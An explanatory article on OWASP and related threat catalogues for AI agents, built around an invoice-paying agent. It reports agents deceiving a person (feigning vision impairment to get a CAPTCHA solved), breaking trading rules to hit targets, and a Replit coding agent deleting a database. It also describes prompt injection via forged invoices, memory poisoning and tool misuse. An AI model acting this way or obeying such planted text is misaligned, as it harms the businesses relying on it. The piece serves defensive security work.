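# Security threat catalogues for AI agents that sort risks by component

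## The parts of an AI agent and the purpose of a threat catalogue

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (software that produces text by predicting how a given text continues) chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out with tools. It can search a database, write to a colleague, run a program or move money, and it decides what to do next as it goes, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. A threat catalogue for agents lists the ways such a system could go wrong, with or without an attacker, so that the people who build and defend agents do not have to start a new list for every product.

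Four organisations publish most of the documents in this field. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its Top 10 lists of software risks. Its GenAI Security Project, an open-source community, writes the guidance on AI. OWASP (2026) reported that the project had more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is a non-profit industry association that issues security guidance for cloud computing and now AI. MITRE is a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government and keeps public databases of attackers' techniques. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidelines.

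The guidance these bodies publish on agents is not legally binding. Some NIST standards bind US federal agencies, but a private firm can ignore an OWASP list without breaking any statute. *Agentic AI* (2025), OWASP's December revision of a catalogue first issued in February 2025, includes a notice that nothing in it is legal advice. Some people also work with more than one of these bodies. One of the core contributors to that catalogue lists the CSA as an affiliation, and NIST's lead for adversarial AI reviewed it. Agreement between two catalogues is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their contributors had no ties to each other.

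### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a furniture maker runs an agent that pays its suppliers. A timber merchant emails an invoice for 18,400 euros, and the agent starts work.

The model first plans, breaking the goal (pay this invoice if it is correct) into steps: read the attachment, find the purchase order, compare the two, check the bank details, get approval, and pay. The plan can change along the way. If the purchase order comes to 18,000 euros and doesn't match the invoice, the model has to decide whether to query the difference or carry on. In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance what happens in such cases. Agents differ in how many of these decisions they leave to the model. OWASP describes a range from hardcoded workflows to systems in which the model makes every decision through its own reasoning.

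The agent uses two kinds of memory to make the decision. Short-term memory is everything the model can read during this run: the developer's instructions, the email, the text of the invoice and the results of earlier steps. Long-term memory is kept in an external store and remains after the run ends. Here it holds a note from March that this merchant bills delivery separately, which explains the 400 euros. The agent fetches the note and adds it to short-term memory.

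Tools let the agent act. This agent has a mailbox reader, a connection to the purchase-order database and an interface to the bank. The model cannot move money by itself. It writes a request in a set format, naming the tool, the account and the amount, and the ordinary program around the model carries it out. Many developers now connect tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

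The bank needs to know who is asking, so the agent also has an identity and credentials, in this case a machine account with a secret key. OWASP warns that such accounts, which it calls non-human identities, may lack the session-by-session oversight that a person's login has. Other agents use the login of the employee they work for.

For a sum of this size, the invoice agent messages a second agent, which screens suppliers for fraud and replies that there is no objection. Unless the developers have built in a check on the sender, the first agent accepts that reply without verifying where it came from. A finance manager then receives a short summary with the supplier, the amount, the account and the result of the checks, and clicks to approve. OWASP's catalogue covers attacks on the approver even though the manager is not a component of the software. This is reasonable, since the approver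 often sees only the information the agent selects.

These parts are functions and need not be separate pieces of software. OWASP notes that most deployments build them into one application. It provides a reference architecture, a standard diagram of a system's parts and connections, so that analysts can show where threats arise. Sotiropoulos (2026), a co-lead of OWASP's agent work, presents much the same parts as a history in the slide deck *Agentic Security*. In this account, chatbots with few connections came first, followed by company chatbots that look up documents, and then single agents with planning, memory and tools. Next came groups of agents that exchange messages, at first inside one firm and later across the internet.

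### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Threat modelling means methodically working out how a system could fail or be attacked, preferably before it is built. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* reduces the practice to four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, recommends nearly the same four as a common language for a whole business.

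The first question is "What are we working on?" The furniture maker's team answers with a diagram showing the mailbox, the model, the memory store, the bank interface, the fraud screener and the manager. The second is "What can go wrong?" The team searches the diagram for threats such as a forged invoice, a false note in memory or a stolen bank key. The third is what to do about them. The team might restrict payments to accounts already in the supplier register, or accept the risk for sums under 200 euros. The last is whether the team has done a good enough job, which means testing the result and reviewing it when the design changes.

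A threat catalogue mainly helps with the second question. A reference architecture helps with the first, and OWASP helps with the third by attaching countermeasures to each threat. No catalogue can settle the fourth, because the answer depends on the particular system and on how much loss its owner will accept.

Long before agents, security teams had a checklist for the second question. STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft in the late 1990s, takes its name from six categories:

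- Spoofing: someone pretends to be another person or system.
- Tampering: someone alters data or code without permission.
- Repudiation: someone can deny an action because no reliable record ties them to it.
- Information disclosure: data reaches people who have no right to it.
- Denial of service: someone makes the system unusable for others.
- Elevation of privilege: someone obtains rights that nobody granted them.

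According to OWASP, STRIDE and similar methods are based on conventional software flaws, and practitioners must expand them or map them to the flaws of AI systems. OWASP says little about why, but the invoice agent illustrates one reason. The timber merchant's invoice could be a forgery containing a line of hidden text that directs payment to a different account. If the agent obeys that line, it uses its own key and a tool it has permission to use, pays a sum within its limit and logs everything. No one has stolen a login, broken into a database or gained a new permission. An analyst could still use STRIDE to classify the forgery as spoofing and the hidden line as tampering with the agent's plan, but STRIDE gives the analyst little reason to suspect the text of an invoice.

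Agents can also do damage with no adversary present. OWASP's catalogue includes agents that pursue their goals by forbidden means without any malicious input, a threat that doesn't easily fit in a checklist of hostile acts. OWASP recommends that practitioners look at MAESTRO, a layered extension of STRIDE for agents, but did not build its own catalogue on it. This was because OWASP judged that formal methodologies can put newcomers off, and because MAESTRO also covers older machine-learning threats that OWASP wanted to leave out.

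### Prompt injection

The hidden line in the forged invoice is a prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as instructions even though its source has no authority to give them. Security writers call the injection indirect when, as here, the attacker plants the text in something the agent will read instead of interacting with the agent directly.

The cause is how a language model takes in text. The developer's instructions, the email, the invoice, the note from March and the fraud screener's reply all reach the model as one stream. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from this stream. An accounts clerk knows that an invoice is a document to check and that the boss's email is an order, but nothing inside the model enforces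 that difference.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Developers learned to prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database cannot run the data as a command. David C argues that current language models have no such separation to enforce. Developers can train a model to prioritise its instructions, mark off outside text, or scan for injection attempts. These measures make a successful attack less likely but do not create the missing separation, and he sees a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly fixed the way SQL injection was.

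The technology may change and prove that forecast too gloomy, but his practical advice holds either way. He recommends assuming that some hostile text will get through and using ordinary, predictable code to limit what the model can do next. He likes a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The rule would keep the invoice agent from doing its whole job, which is to read outsiders' documents and then spend the company's money. The furniture maker would have to divide that job, for instance by letting the model extract the figures and leaving payment to a fixed program that pays only registered accounts.

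### The confused deputy

Prompt injection explains only how the forger gets the agent to ask for the wrong payment. Security engineers use an older idea, the confused deputy, to explain why the bank complies. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them.

*The Confused Deputy*, published by Hardy in 1988, gave the problem its name. It tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the engineers had given it permission to write in its own directory, which also held the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission,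 and the billing information was lost. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to keep them apart. He wanted to replace general permissions with "capabilities", each of which identifies one file and carries the permission to write to it.

The invoice agent is in the same position as the compiler. It can order transfers from the furniture maker's account, which a forger cannot do directly, and it acts on text that the forger wrote. The bank checks the agent's key, finds it valid and pays. The problem is worse when credentials pass between agents. Sotiropoulos describes a coding assistant with a powerful access token for a company's code repositories. The token leaks to a less privileged agent when one hands a task to the other. An attacker who could never have used the token directly then sends the second agent a request that makes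 a private repository public.

Hardy thought the problem could be solved, and for compilers it was. But David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because a program that cannot reliably tell whose words it is acting on cannot reliably choose the right authority. Part of Hardy's remedy still applies. If the agent's credential allowed payments only to the timber merchant's registered account, the forger would get nothing even if the hidden line confused the model.

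### One theft under two headings

There are two main ways to classify threats to an AI agent. A component-indexed taxonomy groups threats by the part of the agent where they enter or act. A harm-centred taxonomy groups risks by the kind of damage done and who bears it.

If the finance manager approves the forged invoice, the company loses 18,400 euros. OWASP describes a very similar scenario, in which injected instructions make a business assistant replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and a trusting user makes the transfer. OWASP classifies this as human manipulation because the attack exploits the user's trust in the assistant. A harm-centred taxonomy would classify the same event as a financial loss through fraud, borne by the furniture maker and perhaps also by the real merchant if the forgery delays a genuine payment.

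If an attack causes the same harm by a different route, its classification by component has to change, but its classification by harm does not. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a finance operator who approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant reports that it has verified the policy requirements, when its check relied on a false entry in its memory. He classifies this as exploitation of human trust, but an analyst who cared most about the entry point, the component through which an attack first reaches the agent, could classify it under memory. Under either choice, the harm is financial loss. The route is more useful to a developer deciding where to put a safeguard, while an insurer would start from the loss.

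### Excessive agency

Before OWASP had a catalogue for agents, it covered most of the invoice agent's problems under a single entry, "excessive agency", in its Top 10 for applications built on language models. The entry appeared in the first edition as *LLM08*, then moved up to sixth place in the 2025 edition and third in the August 2026 edition.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces it to three root causes, and the furniture maker's agent could easily have all three. The agent has excessive functionality if the mailbox tool, bought for reading invoices, can also send and delete mail. It has excessive permissions if the bank key opens all the company's accounts when the agent needs only one.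 It has excessive autonomy if large payments go out without anyone checking them. OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a mailbox through a plugin that can also send messages. A hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward what it finds. A plugin that could only read, a read-only login or a person who had to press "send" would have prevented the leak.

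The definition deliberately applies whatever the cause, so a hallucination, an injected instruction and a compromised fellow agent all count as triggers for the same vulnerability. The entry therefore helps a team decide how much power to give an agent, but it is of little use in finding where a threat could enter. Someone who used it to check the invoice agent would limit what the bank key allows, but might never look at who can write to the memory store.

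In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, project leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say that the project had already covered excessive agency in an older list but felt it had to go deeper into the security of agents. The new catalogue gives the technical reason in its entry on tool misuse, the harmful use of a tool that the agent is permitted to use. Older applications use tools within a single session, while agents keep memory and can delegate work to other agents. The entries on tool misuse, privilege abuse and rogue agents all refer back to excessive agency. The catalogue links memory poisoning, the planting of false or hostile content in an agent's memory, to the older list's entry on data poisoning, and the manipulation of an agent's goals to its entry on prompt injection.

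## OWASP's seventeen threats and the six questions that sort them

The first version of OWASP's catalogue had fifteen threats, numbered T1 to T15, and the December revision has seventeen. Sotiropoulos and colleagues called the revision a minor update to align the list with the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of priorities released alongside it. OWASP's other guidance on agents still builds on the longer list. The *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies it to groups of agents and calls it "our master agentic threat taxonomy". The *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) adds technical recommendations for people who build agents.

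### From a diagram to a list

OWASP's contributors used their reference architecture to identify and explain threats, and added material from earlier work by NIST, the CSA, academic researchers and security companies. They didn't follow a formal method. Another group could use the same procedure and produce a different list, because the result depends on who does the analysis and how they diagram the architecture.

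The diagram for a single agent has at its centre an application that takes in text, and sometimes images or sound, and uses one or more language models to reason. The application also connects to services, which include built-in functions, local tools and remote systems. Either the application's own framework calls a service, or the model returns the code for a call and the application runs it. Separate stores hold the agent's long-term memory and any documents it looks up. The diagram for several agents adds messages between them and sometimes a coordinating agent that assigns work.

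OWASP cautions that the agent capabilities in these diagrams are not generally separate components, and that building them that way makes the software much more complex. In the invoice agent, long-term memory is a separate database with its own access controls, but planning is only some of the text the model produces as it works. The furniture maker's team can restrict who writes to the database, but it would have to write extra code to create a point where it could check a plan. Two threats that look alike in the catalogue can therefore take very different amounts of work to deal with.

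OWASP also limited the list to threats that agents introduce or change, and left general software flaws to its older guides. It did not detail the weaknesses of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, because its Top 10 for language-model applications covers them. The leaders of that Top 10 divide the risks in much the same way. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), they assign a risk to the agentic list once the model takes actions, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences.

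OWASP has changed at least once which threats it leaves to its older Top 10. In its introduction to the threats, it still explains that it added no supply-chain threat because the older list already has one, but T17, a few pages later, is supply chain compromise. The explanation is probably left over from the first version, which had no such entry. Some references to the older Top 10 are also out of date. OWASP links code attacks on agents to LLM05, the 2025 entry on output handling, but Help Net Security reports that output handling fell from fifth to tenth place in the 2026 edition, so a reader who overlooks the year in the reference will find the wrong entry.

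### The six questions

OWASP groups the seventeen threats under six yes-or-no questions about the agent and calls the sequence of questions a decision path. A team that answers yes to a question should consider the threats under it. The path starts with the single agent and ends with groups of agents because, in OWASP's view, weaknesses in one agent often lead to failures across a whole system.

In the table, a hallucination is false output that a model presents as fact. RCE, or remote code execution, is when an outsider gets a machine to run code of their choosing. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for messages between agents, while MCP is a standard for connecting agents to tools.

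| Question | Threat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent determine its own steps? | T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or plan |
| | T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent breaks rules or deceives people to reach its goal |
| | T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can reconstruct what the agent did or who was responsible |
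| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory poisoning | False or hostile content in memory shapes later decisions |
| | T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | False information spreads as agents store, repeat and act on it |
| 3. Does it act through tools, commands or integrations? | T2 Tool misuse | An attacker gets the agent to use permitted tools harmfully |
| | T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions |
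| | T4 Resource overload | An attacker uses up computing power, memory or paid services |
| | T11 Unexpected RCE and code attacks | The agent generates or runs hostile code |
| | T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in MCP, A2A or similar standards |
| | T17 Supply chain compromise | A harmful model, library, tool or prompt arrives from a supplier |
| 4. Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | Someone acts under the identity of an agent or a user |
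| 5. Does it need people to reach its goals? | T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | Reviewers receive more than they can check properly |
| | T15 Human manipulation | A compromised agent misleads a person who trusts it |
| 6. Does it rely on other agents? | T12 Agent communication poisoning | False information enters the messages between agents |
| | T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent works inside the group |
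| | T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the trust and delegation between agents |

Each question has its own playbook of countermeasures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. The tools question has six threats and the authentication question only one, but these counts are a poor guide to importance because OWASP divided tool threats more finely and grouped all identity threats, from forged users to stolen machine accounts, under one entry.

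### Goals and memory

The forged invoice contained an order to pay a different account. Goal manipulation (T6) can be subtler, because the attacker changes the agent's goal and the agent works out the steps itself. OWASP describes an agent that processes employees' expense claims. An injection hidden in a submitted document leads the agent to put speed ahead of security, and it then approves large payments without verification. Each later step may follow logically from the corrupted plan.

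The agent accepts the new goal for the same reason that it obeys any prompt injection, and Sotiropoulos warns that one small planted instruction can overturn a whole plan. The instruction can arrive in a document or in a tool's output. An attacker can also split it into minor sub-goals that each look reasonable but gradually move the agent away from its purpose. In another of OWASP's scenarios, the attacker traps the agent in endless review of its own reasoning, so it never reaches a decision.

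OWASP's countermeasures are to validate plans, limit self-review and have another model flag large departures from the agent's goal. The playbook also recommends counting how often an agent tries to change its goals. The second model may have to read the same hostile text, which would leave it open to injection too. A fixed program that pays only registered accounts does not have this weakness. OWASP gives no test results for its countermeasures.

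Memory poisoning (T1) corrupts what the agent has stored, so weeks can pass between the attack and the damage. In OWASP's version for the expense agent, a fraudster keeps submitting slightly altered false claims. The agent flags them at first, but it adapts and eventually approves the pattern as normal. In another scenario, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until it registers charter flights as free. A single false note might be enough to mislead the invoice agent, such as one saying that the timber merchant changed banks in April. The agent would fetch it together with the genuine note about delivery charges and have no obvious reason to trust one more than the other.

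Sotiropoulos says that agents treat manipulated memory as trusted truth in later tasks. By then, the evidence of manipulation may be gone. A person reading the original email might have noticed an odd sender, but a bare note in a database doesn't show who sent it. Sotiropoulos also points to an industry drive to adapt agents through memory instead of retraining the model. Developers control retraining, but memory changes while the agent works, and outsiders may be able to influence that memory through text that reaches the agent.

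The playbook for memory recommends that software scan new entries before it stores them, record their source, and keep the memories of different sessions apart. Snapshots let a team go back to an earlier state after an attack. Recording the source would help a lot with the false note about the bank, because the software could simply ignore any account details that came by email. It would help less with the expense fraudster, whose claims arrive through the proper channel and may each look ordinary. OWASP recommends watching for anomalies over longer periods to catch slow changes like these.

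### Tools and privileges

Tool misuse (T2) can occur even when the tools work correctly and the agent has permission to use them. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker gets a customer-service agent to extract the records of high-value customers and send them out through an automated email system. The company had permitted both actions because the agent needs customer records and email to do its job, but the attacker made the agent combine them in a harmful sequence. In other cases, the attacker manipulates a value the agent passes to a tool, as when a booking system reserves 500 seats instead of one.

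The agent complies because it picks tools to suit a task described in ordinary language, and each call passes its own permission check. The email system can check whether the agent may send email, but not where the contents came from. OWASP warns that an agent can bypass security controls this way even when every interface enforces its restrictions.

Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" lets an agent have any two of these without human approval but requires a person in the loop if it has all three. The invoice agent could easily have all three, since it holds supplier records, reads strangers' emails and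 may have a mailbox tool that can send as well as receive.

For tool misuse, OWASP recommends checks before a tool runs, limits on how often it can run, and logs of its use. These controls apply mainly to single calls. OWASP's playbook comes closer to addressing chains of calls with its advice to look for combinations of commands that circumvent a policy and to require a user's explicit approval for financial actions. OWASP also recommends giving the agent access to a tool only when it needs it and revoking it straight afterwards.

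Privilege compromise (T3) corrupts the permissions an agent works under, so the agent uses rights its owner never meant it to have. OWASP describes an attacker who gets an agent to invoke temporary administrator rights, supposedly for troubleshooting, and then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. In another scenario, an attacker uses an agent with access to several company systems to move from human resources to finance, because nobody limited the agent's scope.

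Agents inherit many of these permissions from a user's session or a service token. Sotiropoulos adds that they often reuse credentials found in their context, their memory or a tool's response, even when nobody intended to pass them on. This is how the coding assistant's access token in his example reached a less privileged agent. Nothing built into the receiving agent makes it refuse a working token. OWASP recommends narrow permissions, extra rights that expire automatically, and no delegation of privileges between agents except in workflows that developers have authorised in advance. Security teams have long used similar controls for people and programs, and none of them relies on the model detecting an attack.

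### Identity, messages and human approval

An attacker can steal and use an agent's identity (T9) without ever sending the agent a message. In OWASP's scenario, the attacker finds a long-lived access token in misconfigured cloud storage. The token belongs to an agent with a formal identity in the company's systems, such as a Microsoft Entra Agent ID. The attacker can then call the company's services directly in the agent's name, bypassing the safeguards on the agent's conversations.

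The thief has corrupted the link between an identity and its rightful holder. The other services, not the agent, accept the false identity because the token is valid, and they keep accepting it until someone revokes or replaces the token. OWASP recommends least privilege and continuous monitoring, including a second model that profiles the agent's usual behaviour. Its playbook also calls for short-lived credentials, which would be the most direct remedy here because a token left in storage would probably have expired before the attacker found it.

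Agent communication poisoning (T12) corrupts the information agents pass to one another. The invoice agent relies on the fraud screener's reply that there is no objection, and an attacker who could write to the channel between them could forge that reply. Sotiropoulos says the weakness arises when agents exchange plans and results without authenticating the sender or checking the message for tampering. In his example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied description. The other agents accept it as a peer and send it messages, which lets the attacker intercept or change privileged instructions.

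OWASP's main countermeasure is cryptographic authentication, which lets the recipient confirm who sent a message and whether it changed on the way, but not whether it is true. In OWASP's example, an agent wrongly accepts an anomaly in a financial transaction as legitimate, and other agents validate the error and act on it. All of their messages could carry valid signatures. For critical decisions, OWASP also wants several agents to agree, but this helps only if they have separate ways of checking the facts, since agents that have all read the same forged invoice may well agree that it is genuine.

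An attacker could also target the finance manager who approves payments. In OWASP's example for T10, an attacker uses prompt injection to send thousands of low-priority requests to the reviewers of expense claims, until they approve fraudulent ones without looking. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals so that people can concentrate on the rest. But this gives the agent more power, and a fraudster who learns the threshold for automatic approval can split a large payment into smaller ones that fall below it. The furniture maker would need to limit the daily total as well as the size of each payment.

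### Applying the questions to the invoice agent

The answer to all six questions is yes for the furniture maker's agent. It plans its own steps, consults notes from earlier invoices, uses a mailbox and a bank interface, authenticates itself with a key, needs the manager's approval and takes advice from the fraud screener. All seventeen threats stay on the list, so the questions have put the team's work in order but haven't reduced it. They are more useful for comparing designs.

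If the team removes the long-term memory and looks up delivery terms in the supplier register instead, the answer to the second question becomes no, and T1 and T5 no longer apply. If the team keeps the memory but replaces the fraud screener with a fixed program, the answer to the sixth question becomes no, and T12, T13 and T14 no longer apply. Making both changes leaves twelve of the seventeen threats. The team can weigh that reduction against what the memory and the second agent contribute.

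However, a careful team would not cross out memory poisoning (T1) or cascading hallucinations (T5) entirely. OWASP's definition of memory poisoning includes short-term memory, which the agent still has while it works on an invoice. Cascading hallucinations can also spread through tools and messages between agents, so they could still affect an agent that has no long-term memory but works with a fraud screener. Removing the other agent does rule out the three threats under the sixth question, since they all need a group of agents. Protocol abuse (T16) stays on the list because OWASP classifies it under tools, which makes sense if the agent reaches its mailbox or database through MCP.

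OWASP's own examples show how much judgement the six questions leave to the analyst. OWASP lists eleven threats for an office assistant, ten for an agent that monitors home security cameras and nine for the expense agent. The expense agent acts through tools, but its threat model includes only two of the six tool threats. It also omits identity spoofing, even though the agent works with roles and permissions in financial systems. The examples may only be meant as illustrations, in which case the omissions mean little, but a reader who applied the six questions to the same three agents would not arrive at OWASP's lists.

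### Problems with the sorting

The fourth question asks whether the system relies on authentication to verify users, tools or services. Taken literally, the answer for an agent that never checks anyone's identity is no, which rules out identity spoofing. This is dangerous because such an agent is the easiest to deceive about who is speaking. A team would do better to ask whether it matters who is giving the agent instructions or acting in its name.

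The placement of repudiation (T8) raises a similar problem. OWASP puts it under the first question, about planning, because an agent that chooses its own steps is harder to audit. But a payment program that follows fixed steps also needs reliable records, and a team that answered no to the first question would not be reminded to keep them.

OWASP files privilege compromise under tools, where an identity specialist might not look for it. The choice is defensible because an agent exercises most of its privileges through tools, and OWASP covers the threat in the playbooks for both tools and identity. Its treatment of protocol abuse is harder to defend, since it assigns the threat to the same two playbooks and leaves it out of the one on communication between agents, despite the threat's name. The entry covers both MCP, which mainly connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to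 each other. In one scenario, a malicious agent manipulates an A2A exchange so that data can be deleted without the user's consent. A team worried about its fraud screener would miss this threat if it turned straight to the sixth question.

These difficulties arise because OWASP did not divide its list by a single principle. Memory poisoning and tool misuse are attacks on a component. Repudiation, one of the six STRIDE categories, is the loss of a security property. "Human attacks on multi-agent systems" is defined by the attacker, "cascading hallucination" by a failure of the model, and "resource overload" by an effect. Such different kinds of categories are bound to overlap. Someone who floods a group of agents with urgent tasks causes a resource overload, but OWASP gives this as an example of a human attack on a multi-agent system. In one of its tool misuse scenarios, the attacker plants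 false information in the agent's memory, which is also memory poisoning.

Real incidents are also hard to classify. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a database. OWASP classifies this incident as a supply chain attack, while Sotiropoulos uses it to illustrate rogue agents.

The overlap is greatest for the office assistant. In eight of its eleven threats, OWASP's example starts with an indirect prompt injection. An attacker can use the injection to poison the assistant's memory, misuse its calendar tool, change its goal, act under the user's name, persuade the user to pay a fraudster, run hostile code, or hide a theft behind a normal-looking summary. In the eighth example, the attack goes unnoticed because nobody kept logs. OWASP classifies these threats by what happens after the injection, and prompt injection has no T-number of its own. A team that treated the eight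 threats as separate entry points would misjudge where to put its defences. OWASP's shorter list for agents also spreads prompt injection across categories, mapping it to six of the ten, according to Help Net Security.

OWASP is also inconsistent about whether misaligned behaviour (T7) needs an attacker. In the summary table, OWASP says the threat arises when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input". In the longer description, attackers exploit prompt injection or an agent's tendency to bypass constraints. The five scenarios that follow contain no attacker. In one, a trading agent breaks the rules to meet its profit targets. In another, an agent pretends to have a vision impairment so that a person it hires will solve a CAPTCHA. Two of the three worked examples include attackers under T7.

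The inconsistency affects the choice of defence, because filtering hostile text doesn't help when there is no attacker. OWASP's countermeasures for T7, which it describes as an early-stage threat, mostly suit the case without an attacker. They include training models to refuse harmful tasks, requiring human confirmation for high-risk actions and testing for deception. Cascading hallucination (T5) is similarly inconsistent. OWASP first explains it as an error that agents reinforce by themselves, but then calls it an attack and includes an attacker in all four scenarios. Splitting each of these threats in two, or recording whether each scenario needs an attacker, would be clearer.

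MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, a playbook that starts from OWASP's original fifteen threats, names twelve gaps in the list. The December update covers at least part of two of them, since T17 includes malicious software packages and T16 includes misleading descriptions of tools. Another gap is that an agent may have permission when it checks but lose it before it acts, and the interval can be long in a slow workflow. None of OWASP's seventeen entries covers this specifically. The playbook also has unofficial threats numbered T16 to T47, so anyone who cites T16 or T17 has to make clear which list they mean.

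Some failures do not belong to any one component. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, identify several that OWASP's guidance for groups of agents does not model adequately. They include reasoning that breaks down along the chain from planning agent to executing agent, and covert coordination that emerges between agents. A simpler case could arise at the furniture maker if the invoice agent's developers assume that the fraud screener checks bank details, while the fraud screener's developers assume that the invoice agent does. Both agents can then work as designed and still let the forged invoice through.

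## Other catalogues: ranked risks, layers and attacker techniques

OWASP's longer catalogue lists false entries in an agent's memory as T1. Other catalogues put the same attack elsewhere because they are organized by different principles. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists only the most critical risks. MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, sorts threats by technology layer. MITRE's ATLAS sorts them by what an attacker does, and Microsoft's taxonomy by how a system fails.

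The false note about the timber merchant's bank illustrates the differences. Suppose a forger planted it in the agent's long-term memory with an email in April. When the merchant sends a genuine invoice in June, the agent retrieves the note and pays the forger. Checking the invoice more carefully wouldn't help, because nothing is wrong with it.

### OWASP's ten most critical risks

OWASP (2025) released the Top 10 on 9 December 2025 and credits more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners with developing it. According to Sotiropoulos, the project aimed to build on its existing guidance and to combine real incidents with expert opinion. It also consulted outside bodies, including the CSA, NIST, Airbus and JPMorgan. Each entry is a risk that contributors judged critical, so it can be a weak component, a way of attacking one or a consequence. OWASP still offered this first edition on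 its page at the start of December 2026.

For each entry, the table lists the closest threats from the longer catalogue. These matches come from comparing the definitions, and OWASP's own cross-references may link one threat to several entries. The last column lists the incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues named at the launch.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Closest threats | Incident named |
|---|---|---|---|
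| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's goal | T6 | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools harmfully | T2 | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on authority it should not have | T3, T9 | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt, model or agent brings in harmful behaviour | T17 | GitHub MCP exploit |
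| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | T11 | Auto-GPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory or context shapes later behaviour | T1 | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | T12, T16 | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | T5 | None |
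| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful | T15 | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts against its owner | T7, T13 | Replit |

Thirteen of the seventeen threats have a close match. The other four are resource overload (T4), repudiation (T8), overwhelmed human reviewers (T10) and human attacks on groups of agents (T14). OWASP's contributors do address some of these. Sotiropoulos, for instance, recommends logging everything an agent does, the obvious remedy for repudiation. But a team that used only the ten headings as a checklist could overlook a finance manager who approves a bad payment because there are too many requests to read. ASI09 covers a different case, in which the manager reads the summary and believes it.

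Four entries correspond directly to components: ASI02 to tools, ASI03 to identity, ASI06 to memory and ASI07 to communication between agents. ASI01 is close to planning, since the agent plans towards its goal. ASI05 concerns running code, an especially dangerous ability, and ASI04 covers parts from outside suppliers, wherever they are used in the agent.

Cascading failures, human trust and rogue agents are not components. For cascading failures, Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and shut down the company's systems, causing an outage. The first agent may have hallucinated the attack or received a forged alert, but both cases fall under ASI08. An agent can likewise go rogue through repeated injections, gradual drift or a compromised part. A team can use these entries to plan how to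 contain damage, but they are little help in finding where an attack would get in.

The forger's note comes under ASI06, which covers the agent's saved memory. Sotiropoulos also includes the documents an agent looks up (the RAG store) and the text in the model's current context. Grouping them is reasonable, because false bank details do the same damage in a note as in a supplier document. The defences differ, though, because the agent's developers control what it saves to memory, while the purchasing department may be in charge of the documents.

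The attack also fits ASI09 if the manager approves the June payment because the agent reports that it checked the bank details. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes a longer chain, in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures and finally too much human trust. A team that assigns each attack to only one of the ten entries would miss how the risks in such a chain connect.

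### Least agency

OWASP introduced the principle of "least agency" with the list. TechRepublic explains it as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Security engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which lets a program reach only the data and functions its job requires, and least agency also limits what the program may decide.

For the invoice agent, least privilege might mean access to one bank account instead of all of them. The forger would still get the money, because the agent pays real invoices from that account. Under least agency, the developers would also ask whether the model needs to choose where the money goes. If a fixed program takes the account number from the supplier register, the false note still in memory can't redirect the payment.

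The principle is a response to excessive agency, the entry in OWASP's older Top 10. Least privilege deals mainly with permissions, so a separate principle for autonomy is useful. But limiting autonomy leaves people with some of the work the agent was supposed to save. When the timber merchant really does change banks, somebody at the furniture maker has to confirm the change and update the register. How little autonomy the agent should have depends on how much the company would pay to avoid that work and how large a loss it could bear.

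### What the launch incidents can support

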